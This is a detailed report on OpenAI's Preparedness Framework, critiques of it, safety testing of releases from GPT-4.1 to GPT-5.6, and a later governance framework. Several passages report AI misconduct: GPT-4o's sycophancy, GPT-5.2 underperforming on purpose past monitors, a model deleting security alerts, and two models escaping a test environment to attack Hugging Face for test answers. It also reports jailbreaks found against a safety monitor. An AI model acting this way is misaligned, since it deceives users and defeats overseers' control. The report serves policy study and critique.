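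Mowshowitz saw this problem and wanted tighter wording. He proposed that OpenAI name the other company, and that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable and that OpenAI's protections clearly went further. Otherwise he thought the clause gave fairly good incentives, because OpenAI would have to draw attention to a competitor's recklessness. But he warned that OpenAI could easily use the clause as an excuse, especially when the competitor was well behind.

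Stein-Perlman called the section good. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he preferred a public promise to nothing. He also thought the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

The same result may also be possible without a formal adjustment, and so without the public acknowledgement that comes with one. The SAG already considers other companies' models when it judges safeguards, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient.

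### Why two close readers reached different verdicts

Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for risks from misaligned models. He thought OpenAI now reasoned more clearly about how tests and protections fit together. He also welcomed the new version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the beta had covered in one sentence.

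Stein-Perlman's main worry was what OpenAI might accept as evidence that a model is aligned. Version 2 lists good behaviour in tests and in earlier releases as possible evidence. He objected that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that testers would never see one. If a model did so once in a million tasks, testers running 100,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the model would do it about 100 times in 100 million real tasks.

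Mowshowitz also preferred the new biological thresholds, liked OpenAI's plan to start work on safeguards early, and appreciated that the company was open about its intentions. But version 2 felt to him "on net like a step backwards". He thought listing plausible routes to harm and giving each its own safeguard could work for today's models, but not for a system smarter than the people writing the list.

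Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had set some thresholds too high. One sign of Critical capability in AI self-improvement is that new model generations arrive much faster for several months, perhaps one every four weeks. Over three months, OpenAI could develop about three new generations, or more if each one speeds up the next, before it could be sure it had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz acknowledged that this was only a backstop, because OpenAI would also treat a superhuman AI researcher as Critical without waiting for months of faster progress.

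He considered the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged, but OpenAI tightened its policy by making the Critical one easier to reach. The beta required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems".

Much of the disagreement arose because Stein-Perlman mostly compared the two versions of the framework, while Mowshowitz asked whether the policy would work for a superhuman system. They agreed that OpenAI's leadership could do as it liked. Mowshowitz wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board each to have a veto.

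Mowshowitz's warning that Critical capability might not be far away has held up well. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. Yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after it had determined that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

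### Whether the framework guarantees anything

In September 2025, Coggins and colleagues made a more sweeping criticism, arguing that version 2 doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation practice. They used affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible for different people, and treated the policy as the object. In their scheme, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. A chime that reminds a driver to fasten a seat belt is a request, whereas a car that won't start without the belt fastened is a demand. People can work around all of these except demands and refusals.

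The researchers applied these terms to what version 2 says about OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks that OpenAI prioritises with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 types. They found that OpenAI requests some evaluations but demands none, and concluded that the framework encourages the release of models with medium capability for severe harm. They also concluded that it allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

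The researchers count three of the 24 types of risk for which OpenAI requests some evaluation and another three for which it requests some research. The count is accurate but not very damning, because the other 18 include unequal performance across groups, environmental harm and AI welfare, which matter but mostly fall outside a policy on mass death and economic catastrophe. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI has other safety policies and that it tests for several other problems.

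The finding that OpenAI demands nothing depends partly on the observation that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no written policy could demand anything, so the method couldn't distinguish a strict policy from a lax one. The researchers also contradict this reasoning when they say the framework "refuses" to let the SAG block leadership's decisions, since a document that can't demand anything can't refuse anything either.

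"Encourages" is also too strong a word for how OpenAI treats medium capability. OpenAI removed the word "medium" and requires no extra safeguards below High, which allows the release of medium-capability models but doesn't urge it. The beta already let OpenAI release models rated medium, and the researchers' own example, o1, came out under the beta.

The researchers' conclusion about the chief executive's power is the most convincing, although the revision inherited this weakness and left it in place. They overstate his power when they write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee. They rely on a May 2024 announcement, and he has since left the committee.

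The paper's title is right in a narrow sense, because a voluntary policy that the chief executive can override is not a guarantee. Such a policy can still influence the company. The researchers studied only the policy's text, so they couldn't measure how much it affected decisions such as OpenAI's cautious rating of ChatGPT agent.

### The changes that matter for frequent updates

Five of the changes matter for frequent updates because each affects whether staff test a small update, how thoroughly they test it, or whether anyone outside the company could notice a gradual rise in capability.

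| Change from the beta | In OpenAI's change log? | Effect on a small update |
|---|---|---|
| No general duty to test after any non-trivial change, and no compute trigger | No | Staff may not test it unless they think it could reach a threshold |
| Exception for models derived from one below High | No | It ordinarily needs no further safety measures |
| Fine-tuned tests only where expected access calls for them | No | Staff know less about what further training could add |
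| No regular third-party audits | No | Outsiders are less likely to check the results between major launches |
| No Low or Medium levels | Yes | Published ratings don't show a gradual rise |
| Persuasion no longer tracked | Yes | No particular effect, because OpenAI dropped the category for large releases too |
| "Unknown unknowns" removed | No | Little |
| Safety drills given lower priority | Yes | Little |
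| Safeguards adjustable after a rival's release | Yes | No particular effect, because the clause concerns a whole area of capability |

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety evaluations of powerful new models. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A company that frequently releases improved models has many opportunities to make that decision.

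OpenAI's change log omits four of the five changes that matter most for frequent updates. OpenAI discussed faster releases openly at the start of version 2, so the omissions don't show that it meant to hide the changes. But anyone who relied on the log would have learned much more about which risks OpenAI had stopped tracking than about which updates it might no longer test.

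## How OpenAI handled model updates from April 2025 to mid-2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Over the next fifteen months it often released new and updated models, sometimes only a week apart. It published long reports of test results for some of them, and a single sentence or nothing for others.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

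OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report that AllSides (2025) excerpted.

OpenAI gave fuller reasons in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It argued that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with a model, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. It also said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3.

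The most relevant of these reasons is the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had tested and found below High in every Tracked Category. A model weaker than o3 in every respect should also be below High, but a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at one dangerous skill. OpenAI could have addressed this doubt by publishing a page of scores.

OpenAI may well have run the tests without publishing the results. The beta framework was still in force on the release date, and it required tests after any non-trivial change in capability, even if the model was not at the frontier.

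The safety scores VentureBeat reported in May concerned more ordinary problems. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, lower than o3 and GPT-4o-mini. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. Neither result suggests that the model could cause severe harm, but customers would want to know about both before switching to it.

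### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes and checks a routine update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, each with new post-training. Staff often test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate the result.

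During reinforcement learning, each response gets a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it is safe. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If it has 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened its main signal.

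The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

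Nothing in the Preparedness Framework would have stopped this update. A sycophantic chatbot can badly hurt someone in a mental health crisis, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon or attack a power grid. OpenAI wrote that it checks for severe risks in "potentially frontier models", so it may not have run those tests on an update to a year-old model. The beta's persuasion category probably wouldn't have helped either, because it concerned how well a model could change people's minds, and this one mostly agreed with them.

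The episode is still a warning about tests for severe harm, because a dangerous capability could reach users through the same release process. Changes that look harmless individually can have a large effect together, and good scores can outweigh an expert's vague but correct suspicion. OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when test scores were good, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That statement is hard to reconcile with footnote 6 of version 2, which exempts most models derived from a model below High, although the footnote concerns only severe harm.

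### gpt-oss, a release OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a day because it ran the model on its own computers. It gave up that control over gpt-oss-120b when it released the model's weights for anyone to download in August 2025. Although gpt-oss-120b was a new model, not an update, it is the clearest example of how release conditions can change what OpenAI needs to test.

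Before the release, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train the model to reach the High threshold. Staff fine-tuned it to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do better at biology and cybersecurity, then ran the capability tests. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below High in both categories and did worse than o3.

To review the method, METR read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on o4-mini. It then made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. OpenAI took these and other reviewers' comments into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss.

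OpenAI kept the review narrow. It accepted recommendations only if they concerned drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. This ruled out, for example, a long laboratory study with novices. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about mitigations. METR didn't assess AI self-improvement or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

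OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's breakdown adds up to eight: five of the seven on drawing out capabilities, two of the six on additional tests, and one of the three requests for information. By METR's count, OpenAI did not implement the one recommendation on mitigations. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

Much of the useful advice concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix a faulty laboratory procedure. It mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for further checks on the test, and OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated models' scores, then reran all the models. OpenAI also added training examples that resembled the test, using o3 to insert errors into biology procedures. Although an attacker wouldn't train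 a model for this particular test, doing so makes a low score much more convincing evidence that the model lacks the ability.

METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's criteria for a High rating. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI described a holistic process. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them. METR could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the scores, but not what scores would have led to a High rating. By November 2025, OpenAI had published at least one threshold, for TroubleshootingBench.

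METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft, but METR said its conclusions had not changed.

METR also gave an example that OpenAI's threat model left out. A biology company could heavily retrain gpt-oss and publish the result, and others could then build on it. Anyone with the weights can make incremental updates, but the framework covers only OpenAI's own.

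### How GPT-5 ratings carried over to later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a full system card and treated its reasoning model as High in biology. For the next few versions it mostly published shorter documents that referred back to that card. Carrying over a High rating is cautious, because the new version keeps the strict safeguards whether or not it needs them. But a rating below High can go out of date whenever a model improves, so each update needs fresh evidence.

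OpenAI tested for this but didn't always publish the evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) gave no scores to support the SAG's finding that GPT-5-Codex was below High in cybersecurity, even though the model had improved significantly at hacking challenges and simulated network attacks. OpenAI did describe extra monitoring and said it was preparing stronger safeguards for later models.

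OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) included some of the missing results two months later. GPT-5-Codex passed two simulated attacks that GPT-5 had failed, and both models failed two others. These results support the SAG's finding, and OpenAI could have published them, or similar ones, in September.

GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered the Preparedness Framework in one paragraph, without any scores. OpenAI kept the High rating in biology. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it wrote that tests of near-final checkpoints showed no "plausible chance" of reaching High.

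That phrase comes from version 2's coverage test. OpenAI apparently ran some dangerous-capability tests and used the results to decide that the update didn't need a fuller assessment in those categories. This is sensible, since staff may not know whether an update needs testing until they test it. But readers can't judge what "plausible" meant here without knowing how far below the thresholds the model scored.

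OpenAI gave much more space to ordinary safety, including new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which were relevant to the problems with GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on these two tests than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, but better than the August version. The blogger Simon Willison wrote at the time that he found the addendum frustrating because it gave almost no detail about what OpenAI's internal benchmarks tested.

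The comparison with the August and October versions also shows that OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant without changing its name. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, warns that its scores for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from those published at launch. A system card therefore describes a model as it was on one date, and users may later get a different version under the same name.

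OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 18 November, far more thoroughly. It was OpenAI's first model trained for compaction, which condenses earlier work so that a task can continue beyond the amount of text a model can handle at once. This made it better at long tasks, including hacking. It passed all four simulated attacks for which OpenAI had scores from earlier models, and two of four new ones.

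Outside testers saw a much smaller improvement. The security company Irregular found the model's hacking skills similar to GPT-5's or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium and 1 hard. METR estimated that the model could complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5. The margin of error for the newer model ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the two models may have been equally good.

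Neither group made full use of compaction in the time available, which may explain why they saw less improvement than OpenAI did. The SAG recommended against a High rating in cybersecurity. It also advised OpenAI's leadership to make the cybersecurity tests harder, build safeguards faster, and keep making sure that outside testers could draw out its models' capabilities. This is one of the few published cases in which the SAG's advice went beyond the rating.

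OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Its system card again reported no plausible chance of the model reaching High capability in cybersecurity or self-improvement, this time after testing final checkpoints. On 24 April 2026, more than four months after the release, OpenAI added a section to the card on how well monitoring the model's written reasoning worked. Monitors were substantially worse at catching deliberate underperformance by GPT-5.2 than by GPT-5. In some tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it shouldn't use a hint but still gave wrong answers more often.

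OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result it could have left out. But it published the result a day after releasing GPT-5.5, so anyone deciding how far to trust GPT-5.2's reasoning learned of the problem when the model was already out of date.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, the company treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

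Only one of the tests showed a clear improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High seven weeks earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on professional hacking challenges.

On CVE-Bench, the test with vulnerable web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87. OpenAI uses this test to measure consistency, and it said GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High, so the threshold apparently lay between those scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the 3-point gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance.

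Irregular saw even less of a difference. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and describes the High rating as conservative. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well in all three of Irregular's categories:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
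| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

These figures are an imperfect comparison because the models didn't all use the same supporting software. GPT-5.2 Thinking was also far behind in OpenAI's own simulated attacks. Still, the figures make it hard to accept that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High in December while a similar model might have reached it eight weeks later. Either the February rating was very cautious or the December one was too confident. A cautious rating is the better mistake, but the contrast suggests OpenAI was using "no plausible chance" too freely.

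Along with the rating, OpenAI imposed restrictions. It delayed full access through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own software and run it at scale. It also reserved some sensitive uses for vetted security professionals, as Fortune (2026) reported. An automated monitor checked for dangerous requests, and OpenAI could send risky traffic to a weaker model or suspend an account.

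OpenAI had hired experts to attack the monitor for 3,526 hours. They found six universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that worked on every dangerous request in the test. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided the jailbreaks should not block the release, because an attacker would still have to get past its other protections, such as account bans.

Most of this testing took place before the final model existed. The experts worked with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December and were using GPT-5.2-Codex by January. OpenAI acknowledged that the final model could change some results but thought the effect would probably be small, which is reasonable because the monitor sits outside the model.

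### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The High rating also triggered, for the first time, version 2's requirement for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The concern is that a misaligned model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, and would have the hacking skills to succeed.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

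OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would make the intended meaning more explicit in a future version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

Calvin's reading is more natural because the cybersecurity requirement has no condition about autonomy. A separate passage in version 2 suggests a misalignment report for High models with long-range autonomy, which could support OpenAI's reading. But that passage applies to all three categories, so it makes sense without narrowing the stricter rule for cybersecurity. OpenAI also announced its interpretation with the first model the rule applied to, when it had the most to gain from a narrow reading.

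Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. The evidence it had was mixed:

- The model couldn't complete any of Irregular's longest scenarios, and often lost track of its reasoning between stages.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult security problems.
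- OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts it had set off.

OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards. Instead it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that the model lacked the ability.

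OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for five months, and it thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, because it happened after the fact and couldn't prevent harm.

The complaint had possible legal consequences under SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and violations can cost a company millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose and change their own rules as long as they are honest about them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

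The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, writes that the models reportedly worked by themselves for days and that Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions but promised to publish a technical report after a review.

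The July incident involved newer and stronger models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But only about five months later, OpenAI had models that seemed to meet even its own narrow reading of the condition.

### Smaller models and the releases up to July 2026

A week after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a smaller and much faster coding model. The exception in footnote 6 would not have covered a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI was treating the larger model as High. OpenAI tested Codex-Spark and concluded that it had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI reported this in one sentence of the launch announcement, which gave no scores and didn't mention self-improvement.

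In early March, OpenAI published a longer document for GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the quick versions of ChatGPT meant for everyday conversation. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) says even less about severe risks and has no section on the Preparedness Framework. It reports that the model was worse than GPT-5.2 Instant at avoiding prohibited sexual content and at handling conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm during trials with users, and said it would investigate the difference.

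Nine weeks later, in May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described the successor to GPT-5.3 Instant as the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI had published no rating with GPT-5.3 Instant in March. It may have tested that model and found nothing worth reporting, but without scores, outsiders could not tell how close the model had come to High. The earlier record is also confusing, because the GPT-5.1 addendum had applied the High biology rating to GPT-5.1 without excluding its Instant version.

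OpenAI gave its leading models much more attention. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, which OpenAI adapted from those for GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran its full set of safety tests, had experts probe the model's advanced biology and cybersecurity skills, and collected comments from nearly 200 early users, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

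OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. It then published the system card for the full release on 9 July. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the smallest, so a High rating no longer distinguished its best model from its cheapest.

The table lists the main releases in this period. In July 2026, OpenAI still rated its newest models below High in AI self-improvement.

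| Release | Date | Treated as High in | Main safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No rating published | None at release |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | None | System card |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025, later withdrawn | No rating published | Post-mortem |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | None | Model card and a paper on malicious fine-tuning |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Biology | System card |
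| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | Biology | Addendum without dangerous-capability scores |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Biology | Addendum without dangerous-capability scores |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | Biology | System card with outside tests |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Biology | System card, extended in April 2026 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | Biology | Addendum |
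| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity | System card with outside tests |
| Codex-Spark | 12 February 2026 | None | One sentence in the launch announcement |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Early March 2026 | No rating published | System card without a Preparedness section |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity | System card |
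| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity | System card |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity | System card |

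## The lighter checks and six-month reviews OpenAI added in May 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a second set of rules that apply when it updates a model. The framework describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so an update may have to satisfy both documents.

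Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no schedule for reassessing a model that OpenAI has already released. The new framework has one, and it gives examples of events that should prompt a fresh assessment. For EU purposes, the new framework is only the public summary of a fuller safety framework, which may cover some of what the summary leaves out.

### Which models and harms it covers

Under the Preparedness Framework, staff ask what a model might be able to do. The Frontier Governance Framework instead covers models that meet legal definitions, which depend partly on training compute. EU law, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A small distilled model might therefore fall outside the new framework even if the Preparedness Framework covered it.

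The new framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Version 2 starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a poisoning that killed 200 people would count only under the new framework.

This difference affects testing less than a reader might expect from the numbers. For most risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. In biology and chemistry, it defines Tier 2 in almost the same words as High and Tier 3 in almost the same words as Critical, so staff can probably use the same tests for both frameworks. The lower harm level matters more when they decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

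The list of risks also differs. Besides cyber attacks and weapons, it includes loss of control (people becoming unable to direct or shut down a model) and harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion category OpenAI dropped in 2025. But OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. An update that made a model more manipulative might therefore reach users before anyone noticed.

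### When OpenAI must revise a model report

OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model the new framework covers. Unlike the internal Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, this report also goes to a public authority when the model falls under EU law.

The EU requirements come from a Code of Practice that companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires these companies to give the Commission's AI Office each report, normally without redactions. They must also give the office access to a revised report within five business days after the revision is approved.

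OpenAI says it will revise the report on a model under EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- Further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities.
- New uses of the model, or new integrations into OpenAI's systems, materially increase risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

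This rule suits frequent updates better than version 2's example about incremental updates, because it doesn't require a capability increase to be unexpected. It also gives staff something definite to check, because OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. In 2025, thezvi had recommended much the same thing, urging evaluators to state the assumptions behind a rating.

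The Code also requires each report to describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capability. If OpenAI does this carefully, staff will have a written forecast, which version 2 never required, to compare with an update's results.

OpenAI says it will complete a risk assessment before it revises a report, but it doesn't say whether it must do either before releasing the update. Under the Code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a revised report must finish both the full assessment and the report before it puts the changed model on the market.

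A full assessment can be slow. The Code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most risks and methods. GPT-5.6 received its August update exactly four weeks after its release. Companies can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, and they can start testing before an update is finished. Even so, OpenAI could hardly run a full assessment of every update if updates came every four weeks, so it needs a quicker way to find the ones that require it.

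### The optional light-touch evaluations

OpenAI's quicker method is the light-touch evaluation. The Code gives automated tests as an example. It exempts light-touch evaluations from its standards for full evaluations, such as using independent outside evaluators. OpenAI would use the results to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or a revised report.

Running light-touch evaluations on every update would largely remove the circularity in version 2, where staff may need test results to know whether an update requires testing. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them, and that the occasions "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI could therefore release updates without running any of these evaluations and still comply with this part of its framework.

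The Code is stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, companies "will" run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they describe and justify in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's public summary doesn't justify its two examples. The fuller framework may do so, but outsiders can't tell from the summary which updates OpenAI tests.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code and written for a hypothetical developer, already had more definite wording. Its suggested trigger points include every doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase, and the moment before a model gets new tools. OpenAI dropped the first of these from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The second would be more useful for frequent updates, because it applies however little compute the training used.

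### The six-month decision and its exceptions

Even if nothing prompts an earlier revision, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to revise the reports on its most capable frontier models. It considers a revision unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

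OpenAI's version is looser than the Code's. The Code requires a revised report at least every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI promises only to decide whether to revise its report. The Code's first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are all unchanged, while OpenAI mentions only material changes in capabilities. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable would qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's.

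The "similarly safe or safer" exception sounds the vaguest, but Appendix 2.2 of the Code defines it in some detail. The company compares the model with a safe reference model, separately for each risk, and three conditions must hold:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of both general ability and the specific dangerous ability. The company can disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
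- No other known difference between the models would foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

The second condition is stricter than the standard OpenAI applied in August 2026, when it skipped the self-improvement tests on GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's general scores had barely changed. General scores alone would not satisfy Appendix 2.2. The Code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. The margin matters because some of OpenAI's biology tests are too small to distinguish a 4-point increase from chance.

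The restrictions on reference models limit gradual drift. A reference model must have gone through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report, unless the model was on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025. OpenAI therefore couldn't compare a fifth update with a fourth that had skipped the assessment, and would have to go back to a version it had fully assessed.

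In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos called the notion of safer models "pretty broad ranging". In his example, a company trains three sizes of model together and demonstrates that the largest is safe. The company then has much less to do for the other two if they have similar protections. That is reasonable because smaller models are usually weaker. The exception should rarely help with an update that makes OpenAI's best model substantially better, because the new version would score higher than any reference model.

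### One update under both frameworks

Suppose OpenAI gives a model further post-training on laboratory procedures. The model scored 50 on a hypothetical biology test at its last full assessment, and the indicative threshold for High is 70. The new version scores 62, about what staff expected.

Under the Preparedness Framework, staff could disagree about whether the update is covered, because the increase was expected but a model that scores 62 might plausibly be High. Nobody has to run the test until staff settle this, so they may not know that the model scores 62.

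Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the expected increase clearly counts as a change through post-training. Whether it undermines the basis for accepting the risk depends on what that basis was. If OpenAI accepted the risk because the model was well below the threshold, the drop in that margin from 20 points to 8 is a strong reason to reassess.

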